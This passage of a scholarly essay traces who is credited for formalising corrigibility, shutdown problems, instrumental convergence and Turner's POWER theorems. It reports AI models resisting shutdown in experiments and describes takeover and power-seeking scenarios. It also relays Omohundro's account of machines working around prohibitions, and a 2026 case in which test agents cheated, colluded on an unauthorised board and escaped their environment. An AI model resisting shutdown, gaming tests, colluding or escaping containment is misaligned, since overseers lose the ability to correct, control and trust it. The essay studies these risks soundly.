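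Thorstad replies to Thornley's theorem with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has made a request, and a request can change those preferences. It is evidence that something is badly wrong, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that cares at all about what people want may also object to ignoring it. Thornley had argued that nobody can be sure of building an agent that always does what people want. Thorstad answers that an agent that falls short of this need not be so indifferent to people that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

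Thorstad makes a similar point about experiments. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% or less in the two OpenAI models, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Thorstad objects that nothing serious was at stake, and that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in a separate study of three models.

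The narrower problem deserves separate treatment, and Thorstad shows that the theorem alone does not prove it is hard. But he assumes that the agent understands a request roughly as its makers intended. Carey's robot received clear orders and ignored them because of a single sign error. Thorstad could answer that a modern system is unlikely to be so badly confused, but none of these theorems can settle that empirical claim.

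### Who is the formaliser?

These definitions apply to different kinds of things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot's choice in a game, Carey and Everitt defined a property of an agent paired with a particular person, and Hudson defined a property of goals. An agent can therefore be corrigible by one definition and not by another. This fits Carnap's view that several explications of one concept can coexist. But saying that someone "formalised corrigibility" is a poor way to assign credit, because it suggests that the field has accepted that person's definition as the concept.

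Credit is clearer when the formal property has its own name. Carey and Everitt can have full credit for shutdown instructability, whether or not it turns out to be what people meant by corrigibility. But fewer people search for an unfamiliar term, so formalisers are tempted to call their property "corrigibility" instead.

Meanwhile, the 2015 paper "Corrigibility" has gained from the competition, because rival formalisers need a common standard for comparing their designs. Holtman, Hudson and Nayebi all measure theirs against its informal list of desiderata.

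The first of the four conditions from the Wheeler-DeWitt case holds more clearly in this period than for the 2015 paper. Everyone who formalised corrigibility in these years could start from a published statement of the idea, and most said they did.

The second condition also holds, at least for those who worked from the list. Soares and colleagues had documented the obstacle by showing that their own formula failed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly avoided it by changing the problem, and Thorstad doubts that it matters much for the largest risks.

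The third condition fails for the problem as a whole. Researchers have claimed success several times, but the next person to work on the problem has usually treated it as unsolved. Holtman wrote in 2019 that his paper "closes the major open points". Four years later, Carey and Everitt grouped his work with other indifference methods and wrote that no algorithm so far met all the 2015 criteria. In the workshop version of the paper, Nayebi announces the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". According to Hudson's paper, the existing literature has no goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives.

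Some smaller pieces of the formal work have been accepted. Nayebi used Carey and Everitt's theorem to prove that his own agent benefits people, which is the kind of use by someone else that the third condition requires. The off-switch game has been used more widely. Other researchers have extended it to include less rational people, private information and extra rounds, and Nayebi stated his main results in it. Of all the formal work on corrigibility, it comes closest to something others calculate with, as Wheeler's circle did with DeWitt's inner product. But it did not solve the problem that Soares and colleagues had posed, so its creators have a good claim to credit for the game and a much weaker claim to credit for corrigibility.

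## 2008 to 2026: from "basic AI drives" to theorems about power-seeking

Most research on shutdown assumes that a machine would have a reason to stay on, whatever its goal. This is one case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. Unlike corrigibility, which is a property that designers want, instrumental convergence is a claim that could be true or false, so someone who formalises it can try to prove it as well as define it.

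### Minsky and the Riemann hypothesis

The best-known early example is a machine with the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The machine takes over the Earth to build computers for the job. (The task itself is now out of date: as Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof in November 2026 that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude.)

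People usually credit this example to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, but the evidence is thin. In the 2003 edition of their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote that Minsky "once suggested" that such a program might take over all the Earth's resources to build supercomputers, without saying when or where he suggested it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites a later edition of the textbook for a grimmer version, in which the machine uses up the planet "along with everyone on it".

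Eliezer Yudkowsky described much the same scenario two years before that edition of the textbook. In the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" of his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an AI exterminates humanity while turning the solar system into "computronium", matter rearranged to do computation. Yudkowsky names no source there and introduces the scenario as a variant of one of the failures that people asked about most often, so the idea was probably already in circulation. According to the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* page, it "possibly originates" with Minsky. Minsky may well have been first, but the evidence for this is a second-hand report.

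The example connects only one goal to one disastrous plan, so someone still had to argue for the thesis that many other goals lead to the same plan.

### Convergent subgoals in 2001

Yudkowsky made that argument a few pages later. He wrote that some subgoals are "convergent across multiple possible supergoals" and would appear without anyone designing them. His examples included self-enhancement, curiosity, preserving one's current goals and converting the solar system into computronium. He explained survival the same way. An agent with almost any goal wants the future to contain something effective that shares the goal, and staying alive is a simple way to arrange that.

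Yudkowsky also gave exceptions. A mind whose goal is to end itself has no reason to survive, and neither does one whose task can't be undone once finished. He concluded that convergent subgoals were not "a killer problem", because a system has no special reason to adopt a subgoal that conflicts with its own goal, even if that subgoal serves most other goals. But he thought they were the main reason to make sure that the first superintelligent AI was friendly.

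On Merton's scale this is at least an anticipation, since Yudkowsky stated the general claim and followed up several of its consequences. He also guessed that "there is probably a theorem" to the effect that every specific goal has some subgoals that are *not* convergent, and in a footnote he suggested computing averages over a whole population of goals. Readers who know the later theorems could easily mistake these remarks for a forecast of them, but the theorem he had in mind is a different claim, about where convergence fails.

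### Omohundro's drives

Steve Omohundro arrived at a similar list through economics. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improving machines would converge on a design derived from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. Such machines would have four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. His better-known 2008 paper added drives towards self-improvement and protecting the machine's utility function. He called these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

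Omohundro took the machine's present goal and asked how each possible event would affect it. If a machine changes its own code and breaks, it can no longer promote the goal. If it accidentally garbles its description of the goal, it will keep working, but for something else. He pointed out that either result is a catastrophe when judged by the present goal, so the machine has a strong reason to study any modification carefully before making it.

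Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent such behaviour just by forbidding it. A machine given a revulsion against changing its own code would still have a reason to improve itself. In a talk about the 2008 paper, he said that the machine would treat the revulsion as one more problem to solve. It might build another agent to do the forbidden computations, or write a new layer of software on top of the old code and improve that.

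### What Bostrom added

The usual name came four years later from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, some intermediate goals are convergent because achieving them would make success more likely "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The three lists overlap heavily:

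| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Omohundro, 2007 and 2008 | Bostrom, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal survival | Self-preservation | Self-preservation |
| Preserving current goals | Protecting the utility function | Goal-content integrity |
| Self-enhancement, curiosity | Self-improvement, creativity | Cognitive enhancement, better technology |
| Turning matter into computronium | Acquiring resources and using them efficiently | Resource acquisition |

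Bostrom credited Omohundro in a footnote, calling his two papers "pioneering" and saying that their underlying idea was the same as his own. But he disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that an agent feels and might resist. He pointed out that nobody would call filing a tax return a drive, even though most people have good reasons to do it.

Bostrom's version was also more useful in an argument. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Without it, a critic could reply that a very intelligent machine would have wise goals and do no harm. He then extended the reasoning about resources to goals that look modest. An agent that cares about only one small region of space could still use the rest of the universe for computers and defences. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips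 could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, if it had no better use for them.

Bostrom noted exceptions too. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it in a bargain. It might not need more intelligence if it can rely on good advice, and a latecomer might find that its rivals already hold all the resources. He also warned that knowing an agent's convergent reasons does not make its behaviour easy to predict, since it may act on them in ways nobody has thought of.

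So Bostrom contributed a name, a general statement, a companion thesis and a list of qualifications, but not the basic idea. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* similarly says that Omohundro "first explored" the idea and Bostrom later defended it under a new name. The joint name "Omohundro–Bostrom theory" appeared in print in 2018 but never replaced "instrumental convergence". This division of credit is fair to both men but unfair to Yudkowsky. Bostrom's footnote omits him, although the paper cites him on other subjects, and the wiki's summary omits him too, although he founded the site.

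### A model of resources

None of these authors had defined how wide a "wide range of final goals" is. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made the first substantial attempt to model the idea mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, a 2016 workshop paper. They divided the world into regions and gave the agent a utility function that adds up how well things go in each. The agent can move resources between regions and may be indifferent to what happens in some, including one where people live.

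Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved, in outline, that an agent spares a region it is indifferent to only if stripping that region brings no net gain. Suppose an agent values each unit of material in region A at 1 and does not care what happens in region B. Region B contains 5 units, and extracting them uses up 2, so the agent gains 3 by stripping it. The agent would leave region B alone if extraction used up 6 units, or if its utility function gave enough weight to the people there.

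This model makes Omohundro's reasoning about resources exact and shows that it does not depend on the agent being hostile. However, it assumes the agent can use the resources, and it does not measure what proportion of possible goals would give an agent a reason to acquire them. That proportion was the part of Bostrom's thesis that most needed a definition.

### How POWER works

Turner and colleagues took a Markov decision process and removed its reward function, leaving only a map of which states lead to which. They then asked what an optimal agent would do on that map under every possible reward function.

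Their definition of power starts from a view common among philosophers, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(s) be the value of the best policy that starts from state s, for some particular reward function R. Then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over many reward functions and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and cannot do anything about that reward. The fraction in front turns a discounted total into a reward per step. In a dead end that pays r at every step, for example, V* is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r leaves rγ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives back r.

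Suppose an agent is at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, where the agent stays for ever. The right path leads to a junction with three end states to choose from. The rewards of the four end states are independent, and each is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so rewards along the way don't matter.

If the agent goes left, it gets whatever the one end state pays, which averages 1/2. If it goes right, it can pick the best of three. The chance that all three pay less than x is x³, so the best of them pays 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 on average. The POWER of the left end state is therefore 1/2 and that of the junction is 3/4. Since each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, going right is optimal with probability 3/4. (The two answers on the right are both 3/4 only because of this range of rewards. If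 rewards ran from 0 to 10, the POWER of the junction would be 7.5, but the probability would still be 3/4.)

The result depends on the assumption that no end state is special. Suppose a designer makes the left end state attractive by fixing its reward, and leaves the others random:

| Reward of the left end state | POWER after going left | POWER after going right | Chance that going right is optimal |
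|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Always 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 54% |
| Always 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 14% |

At 0.95, going left instead gives the agent more POWER and is the best choice 86% of the time, even though it leaves the agent with no further choices.

In the middle row, going left gives more POWER, but going right is more often optimal. This can happen because POWER is a mean, while which choice is usually better depends on something closer to a median. Turner and colleagues proved the same point with an example in which every reward is random. One action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the first is optimal only a third of the time. So it isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER.

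POWER also had a predecessor, a measure called empowerment that Christoph Salge and colleagues had described. In a simple deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can bring about, so at the fork it would be log 1 = 0 on the left and log 3 on the right. Turner and colleagues objected that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how far ahead to look, and that it sometimes scores two situations equally even though one gives the agent more control. POWER is built from values, which clearly makes it better suited to a claim about what agents would do with different goals.

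### The symmetry argument

Turner and colleagues used an argument about rearranging rewards to keep their whole theory from depending on random rewards. Such dependence would be unsatisfying, because nobody chooses an AI system's goal at random.

Four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. If the largest is on the left, going left is optimal, but swapping it with any of the three rewards on the right makes going right optimal. The largest is on the left in 6 of the arrangements and on the right in 18, so going right is optimal three times as often, whichever four different rewards are used.

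The argument also covers the designer who fixed the left end state's reward at 0.95. That fixed reward could go in any of four places. Three of them are on the right, and putting it in any of those usually makes going right the best choice. The table does show a real reversal, but most rearrangements of the set-up do not produce one.

The main theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward. Roughly, it applies if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, meaning that some swap of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and if neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes. Then for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The paper uses "most" in this sense. Because the theorem allows a tie, the three-to-one margin at the fork is better than the general guarantee.

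Shutdown is a special case. Designers often represent it as a single state that the agent can never leave, while an agent that stays on can usually reach many other outcomes. In Pac-Man, a wrong turn can end the game at once, while other moves keep thousands of outcomes available. An agent that maximises average reward therefore avoids dying immediately under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's normal score.

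Counting end states makes the theorem general, but it is also a weakness, because the result depends on how the modeller divides them up. Suppose the left path at the fork still ends in shutdown, but the modeller records whether the machine stopped in the kitchen, the hall or the garage. Each side now has three end states, and the advantage of going right disappears. Whether those differences should count depends on what goals the machine might plausibly have, which the theorem does not settle. The can-collecting robot's choice to stay on also depended on a modelling decision, the reward someone had assigned to "off".

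Turner and colleagues were fairly open about the limits of their results, which apply to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and most real tasks are only partly observable. They only conjectured that agents which care enough about the future would accumulate resources at others' expense, and said they did not yet understand when seeking POWER takes it from others. They wrote in their conclusion that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

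### Agents that are not optimal

An obvious next step was to drop the assumption that agents act optimally. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues noted that a person could in theory pick the winning lottery ticket, but that it would be strange to call this the power to win. They therefore defined a version of POWER based on the best policy an agent actually knows.

In their example, an agent could reach five end states, but reaching two of them requires finding one particular action among an astronomically large number. With rewards between 0 and 1 as before, an agent that acts at random gets 1/2 on average. One that has found the three easy end states gets 3/4 and one that knows all five gets 5/6, so on this definition an agent can gain power just by learning.

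In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the symmetry argument also works for agents that are not optimal, as long as changing their target can redirect their choices. For example, an agent at the fork might choose each end state with a probability proportional to its reward. If the left one has a reward of 0.9 and the others 0.1 each, the agent goes left 0.9/1.2 = 75% of the time. If the 0.9 moves to any end state on the right, the agent goes left only 0.1/1.2 = 8% of the time. This agent is far from optimal, but it usually goes right under three of the four placements of the 0.9. The theorem does not apply to an agent that always turns left from habit, because that agent is not retargetable.

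Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár examined the effect of training in a 2023 paper, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Training rules out many goals, because the agent's goal has to fit the rewards it received. But many goals fit the same rewards and differ in situations that never came up in training. They assumed that the agent learns one of these goals, and proved under further simplifying assumptions that it would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This setup is closer to how developers make AI systems, though it still assumes that training produces an agent whose goal is well described by a reward function.

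### The philosophers' objections

Philosophers have mostly questioned what the mathematics implies about real machines. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow also considers an agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices rationality would favour. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving one's desires, and having more choices later, but not towards the other items on Bostrom's list. The bias towards having more choices resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow thought that his findings supported Bostrom's conclusion about catastrophe only weakly.

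Christian Tarsney was more sympathetic. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he defines three strengths of instrumental convergence and acknowledges close parallels with an earlier formal treatment of power, apparently that of Turner and colleagues. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks it may not help much in predicting behaviour, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what the agent wants. For example, a well-stocked library and a well-stocked workshop each make different things possible, so which one gives an agent more power may depend on its goals.

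This problem goes away for an agent that could gain complete control. If one option lets an agent bring about any outcome it likes, it can do at least as well with that option as with any other, whatever it wants. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be a better guide to behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. That is reassuring about weaker systems, but not about a superintelligence without serious rivals, which was one of Bostrom's concerns.

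*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is the most critical of the three. It argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the thesis, on which agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, and that neither the leading informal defences nor the power-seeking theorems establish that version. The objection seems right about the theorems. An agent that turns right at the fork prefers three options to one, but much more would have to happen for it to take over the world. However, the argument for risk never rested on the theorems alone, since its main informal statements predate them.

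Some of the best evidence about real systems is empirical and doesn't depend on either side's mathematics. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risk, investigated what more than 1,200 AI agents had done during OpenAI's tests on a hacking benchmark. The tasks were accidentally impossible to solve legitimately. The agents set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating, and hundreds of them broke out of the test environment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that the agents also worked hard to get better internet infrastructure because it might be generally useful to the group.

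The investigators described this as instrumental convergence, and it is striking evidence that AI agents will pursue generally useful means without being told to. It is weaker evidence of convergence in Bostrom's sense, in which different goals lead to the same behaviour, because the agents were all working on the same kind of task.

### Turner's second thoughts

Turner has since criticised how people use his theorem. In later forum comments, he said he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 conference version of the paper because it might mislead people into thinking that optimal policies are a practical guide to what reinforcement learning will produce. Although he had not found a mistake in the proofs, he objected that researchers kept discussing optimal policies, which they knew how to formalise, when trained systems were what mattered.

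This fits his complaint that Holtman had used "corrigible" for a formal property, and his habit of writing POWER in capitals. But his paper's title says that optimal policies tend to seek power, without the capitals, and many more people read a title than a definition. The paper also encourages the wider reading in places. Its discussion suggests that agents of the kind it describes would generally stop people from deactivating them, and its authors expected the main conclusions to generalise beyond optimal policies.

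DeWitt likewise came to dislike the equation that carries his name, but physicists went on using it. Apparently, a formaliser cannot withdraw a result once other people find it convenient. Unlike DeWitt, who objected to the equation as physics, Turner objects to an inference that the theorem does not support.

### Did the theorem capture the thesis?

The theorem by Turner and colleagues made one part of the thesis precise. It turned Bostrom's "wide range of final goals" into a definite statement about the rearrangements of every reward function, and anyone can check whether the theorem's conditions hold for shutdown in a finite environment. If it had made the whole thesis precise, Turner and colleagues would have a claim to credit like DeWitt's, for turning something people could only argue about into something they could calculate with.

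The theorem replaces the rest of Bostrom's list with a narrower claim about survival and keeping options open. Resource acquisition is only a conjecture in the paper, though Benson-Tilsen and Soares had modelled it separately. Goal-content integrity lies outside the theory because each agent in it has a fixed reward function. A narrower result deserves full credit under its own name, and "POWER" is a fairly good name for this one. But the theorem does not transfer the credit for instrumental convergence, for much the same reason that a theorem about the off-switch game does not transfer the credit for corrigibility.

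The formal work also exposed a gap in the thesis. Bostrom moved from the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of goals to the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The second claim depends on which goals real agents will have, and designers do not choose those goals at random. This step is much easier to notice in a theorem than in ordinary prose, because the theorem defines "most" and the definition counts every rearrangement of rewards equally. Turner and colleagues themselves noted that some arrangements may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they answered that it may still be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

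Exposing the gap may be the most valuable thing the formalisation did, and it resembles Carnap's discovery that "confirms" had two meanings. The formalisers deserve credit for this but are unlikely to get it, since people mostly cite a theorem to support a thesis and seldom to show where it is incomplete. The proposers still get credit for the thesis, but they remain responsible for defending the step that the theorem leaves open.

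### Three conditions applied to POWER

Omohundro and Bostrom had both published the informal claim well before the theorem, and Turner and colleagues quote Bostrom's wording in full. The claim was more plainly available beforehand than in any of the other AI cases.

The 2019 dispute over instrumental convergence is also a reasonable candidate for a known obstacle. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador published "Don't fear the Terminator" that September, and LeCun, Russell and others also debated the thesis in public that year. The sceptics suspected that people feared power-hungry machines because they imagined them as human. Turner and colleagues posted the first version of their paper that December and presented it as a way to clarify the dispute, so the difficulty was on record before the solution. But the dispute was about whether the thesis was true, and it had not stopped anyone from using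 the thesis. Soares and colleagues had relied on it in their work on corrigibility years earlier, without a proof.

The third condition holds only in part. A leading machine-learning conference accepted the paper, and other researchers have extended its mathematics or built on its approach, so the definition met the field's mathematical standards. The paper also answered one version of the sceptics' charge by deriving a tendency to avoid shutdown without assuming anything human about the agent. But the sceptics were talking about machines that people might build, and the theorem's first author now warns against relying on it for conclusions about those machines.

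## 2012 to 2026: whom forums and papers credit in practice

The last of the four conditions from the Wheeler-DeWitt case is that people at the time said they were giving credit for the formal step. For DeWitt, the main evidence was a note Wheeler scribbled on a letter. Such evidence is easier to find in AI safety, because researchers usually say in a few words what they are citing earlier work for.

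### Who gets cited for what

Two papers from the summer of 2026 each cover more than one of the three concepts and review earlier work on them. One is Thorstad's June paper on the shutdown problem. The other is *The Veto Variable*, in which Aaron Kingsley Clark of Eastern University in Pennsylvania argues that an agent with a settled goal has a reason to weaken people's power to override it. The table shows whom they credit, with Nayebi's work on corrigibility added for comparison.

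| Paper | Topic | Idea | Wording or list adopted | Formal results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | Instrumental convergence | Omohundro, Bostrom, Soares and colleagues | Bostrom | Turner and colleagues, Turner and Tadepalli, Krakovna and Kramár |
| *The Veto Variable* | Instrumental convergence | Omohundro, Bostrom | Bostrom | The same three, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares |
| Thorstad | Shutdown | Soares and colleagues | Soares and colleagues, Thornley | Thornley, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues |
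| *The Veto Variable* | Shutdown | Omohundro, Bostrom | Soares and colleagues | Thornley, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues |
| Nayebi | Corrigibility | Soares and colleagues | Soares and colleagues | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Carey and Everitt |

In every row, the proposers get credit for the idea and the formalisers get credit for their own results. None of these writers credits Turner and colleagues with instrumental convergence because they proved a theorem about it. Clark is especially careful to separate his contribution from earlier work. He credits Omohundro and Bostrom with the basic incentive to avoid shutdown, grants that Benson-Tilsen and Soares anticipated the simplest formal result and that Thornley's theorems are a direct precedent for it, and claims credit only for the rest.

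Thorstad introduces Bostrom's sentence about a "wide range of final goals" with the words "More precisely", and Clark writes that Bostrom "states the thesis precisely". Surprisingly, the sentence is in ordinary English, without mathematics. If the field's own standard of precision is what matters, Bostrom met it in 2012, and he did get a large share of the credit. That fits the Wheeler-DeWitt pattern better than the theorem does, except that Bostrom's sentence did not make anything calculable.

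Both papers begin the history of instrumental convergence with Omohundro, as Bostrom's footnote did, and omit Yudkowsky's 2001 argument. People probably learn the history from Bostrom, so they tend to repeat his omissions.

Thorstad writes that Soares and colleagues "originally framed" the shutdown problem in 2015. Five years earlier, Armstrong had described an AI that would seize its own detonator. "Framed" is still a fair word, because Thorstad uses the 2015 paper's general description of a corrigible agent, which has four requirements. Nayebi instead uses the paper's five desiderata for a shutdown button, so writers who credit the 2015 list may mean different lists.

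Reward hacking is the only topic where a formal definition seems to be getting credit for an informal idea. Thorstad cites a 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues and a 2023 paper by Leonard Dung simply for the worry that agents may engage in reward hacking. People had described that worry long before 2022.

These papers are too few to show how the whole field gives credit. Also, their writers work on theory and had reasons to look up the history. Someone who mentions corrigibility in passing in a paper about a new training method probably cites less carefully.

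### Titles, venues and peer review

A paper named after the concept has an advantage. For example, anyone looking for a source on corrigibility will find the MIRI paper "Corrigibility". Armstrong's 2010 report, *Utility indifference*, is named after his remedy rather than the problem, and Miles made his suggestion in a Facebook comment. Titles can also cause confusion. Clark lists the 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues under its title in the conference proceedings, "Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming", but many people know it as a paper on reward hacking.

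Christiano's 2017 post is also called "Corrigibility", so it gives some idea of what a publication venue adds. Clark cites it from Christiano's own website and remarks that the argument is influential but not peer reviewed. The lack of peer review did not prevent the citation, but a reader in a hurry might take the remark as a reason not to cite the post.

Forum posts do get into reference lists. *The Veto Variable* has more than a hundred references, and at least four are to posts on the Alignment Forum. One is Turner's argument that trained systems do not optimise for reward, which Clark uses to limit what Turner's own theorems imply about them. Another is Thornley's proposal to give agents incomplete preferences. Clark calls it the leading proposal on corrigibility and concedes that it falls outside his argument. Both posts have titles that tell a reader what they contain, which a comment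 halfway down a discussion does not. (Carey and Everitt did credit such a comment, by Michael Dennis, so it is possible.)

Many machine-learning researchers give up on a post before considering whether to cite it. In one forum discussion about publishing, a commenter described showing posts to people in the field. Some answered, "never heard of the author, I assume there is a reason for that". Others said they could not tell whether a post was wrong without a clearer connection to code or mathematics. This is only one person's report, but it suggests that formalisers get noticed partly because strangers can check a definition without first having to trust its author.

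People who write the posts often know this and decide that publishing is not worth the effort. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* lists three reasons the AI professor David Krueger heard from them: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world".

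Peer review has also lost some importance within machine learning. Researchers post papers on arXiv first, and by the time of the conference most of the audience has seen the major ones on Twitter. Some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews. So a forum writer who wants credit from this field may gain more from posting a paper on arXiv than from passing peer review.

Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that not publishing creates a moat around one's research, because anyone who wants to work on the topic has to come and ask, and nobody with better skills turns up to compete. He added that he was not accusing anyone of bad motives. A commenter disagreed, replying that posting only on LessWrong brings fewer citations and leaves you "vulnerable to having your ideas stolen". Both effects could be real, since staying on a forum might protect an idea until outsiders become interested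 in it, and then leave its author with a weak claim.

The commenter gave no example of a stolen idea, and the best-documented omissions in this history do not fit the complaint very well. The 2015 corrigibility paper omitted a report by Armstrong, one of its own authors, and Bostrom left out Yudkowsky's convergent subgoals in a paper that cited Yudkowsky on other subjects. In neither case did academics refuse to cite informal work by outsiders. Carelessness, or forgetting who had said what, explains both omissions at least as well.

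### Earlier academic work that alignment researchers overlooked

Academics, in turn, complain that their work goes uncredited. In 2024 an AI researcher at Ericsson listed established research that people working on four topics in alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) had overlooked. He thought that alignment preprints often fail to cite relevant peer-reviewed work because it uses different terms, and that this wastes effort and denies people credit.

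His best example is AI safety via debate, a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person judges which one gave the better information. By then, argumentation researchers had spent about two decades on formal dialogue games, whose rules determine who may speak when, which moves are legal (such as asserting, challenging or conceding a claim) and who wins. The 2018 preprint does not mention this work. Later researchers formalised the debate proposal at least twice, both times using frameworks from the argumentation literature.

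Much of the mathematics applied to AI debate existed before the informal idea did, which complicates the usual division between proposer and formaliser. The people who applied it can claim credit for seeing that it fitted. The people who first developed dialogue games also have a claim, although they were not thinking about the safety of advanced AI.

A commenter objected that some of these demands were like asking why a paper on human psychology did not cite one on mice. The Ericsson researcher replied that nobody has to cite everything relevant, but that he expected people to search the literature by keyword and address whatever looked closely related. A keyword search works badly, however, when two groups use different words for the same thing, which was his original complaint. He also named an exception, a preprint on cooperation between AI systems, which reviews earlier work well.

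Researchers in natural language processing have a similar complaint about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside neural networks. According to Transformer, they say newcomers do not engage with the mainstream venues and tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Merton would have pointed out that rediscovery at least helps an idea spread, but that is little comfort to the first discoverers if people who learn of the idea this way cite the newcomers.

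The neglect was mutual. Krueger told Transformer that, until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

### Hadfield-Menell, Habryka and the meaning of CIRL

About a decade after Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues published cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the theory behind the off-switch game, he criticised the LessWrong community in a series of Twitter posts for misreading it. He had meant CIRL as a language for describing a class of alignment problems precisely and comparing possible solutions. By his account, readers took it for a proposed solution, argued that it would not work, and told each other that the research was a dead end. He guessed that at least four out of five professionally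 trained researchers who tried to engage with the community had similar experiences.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that the forum had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments about CIRL. He had read the paper more than five times and spent over 50 hours on the subject, but could not find any comment on the forum in which Hadfield-Menell had tried to correct the misunderstanding. His main point was that Stuart Russell, a much better known co-author of the paper, had been promoting CIRL in public as a new framework for developing AI, and the forum's critics were answering him. Habryka agreed that the paper itself was measured.

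Hadfield-Menell replied that he had explained the idea in person to many people from LessWrong, and that readers should judge it by the paper. In academic communities, he said, a paper is fixed once it is written, and it usually does not matter who wrote it. Habryka called this made up, saying that academics constantly use an author's talks, posts and other statements to interpret a paper. Hadfield-Menell later said he was describing how people ought to treat his work. Habryka's account of what academics do is more accurate, but that does not mean one co-author's public statements should determine the meaning of a paper that others also wrote.

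Lawrence Chan, who had been at Russell's research centre in Berkeley, agreed with part of each account. He agreed that Russell had spoken about CIRL more often and differently, and that Hadfield-Menell had not made his case on the forum. But Chan doubted that the forum had engaged well, because the typical commenter had probably not read the paper. He also thought MIRI deserved some blame for its uncharitable treatment of this work.

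Chan added that academics misread CIRL too. Some papers from the Berkeley centre had treated it more as an algorithm than as a framework, and peer reviewers elsewhere had harshly criticised a paper about the framework because they expected an algorithm. Rohin Shah, another researcher from the centre, had written in a series of forum posts that CIRL was "not meant to be a blueprint for a value-aligned AI system". Chan thought that a better remedy would have been to spend about 25 hours applying CIRL to the proposals that LessWrong readers cared about, because this would have shown people what the framework was for.

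Hadfield-Menell's weakest argument was against Carey, whose paper about a robot with a sign error had challenged the off-switch result. He said the paper merely introduced new assumptions and would not pass peer review anywhere, but Clark cites it as published in the proceedings of a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society.

Much of this dispute comes from using one name for both a mathematical framework and a public claim about how to build safe machines. Hadfield-Menell wants credit for the framework and no blame for the claim. DeWitt and Wheeler divided the work similarly, with one supplying the mathematics and the other travelling and telling people what it meant. Publicity helped the formaliser in that case, but it can also leave a formaliser answering for things he did not say.

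### What language models do to attribution

Researchers increasingly find and summarise earlier work with language models, which could make any of these problems worse. Radu and Rocher (2026), in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, point out that a careless citation both credits the wrong person and shows that the writer does not know the field well. They worry that models will favour famous people and articles over original sources, much as people do under the Matthew effect.

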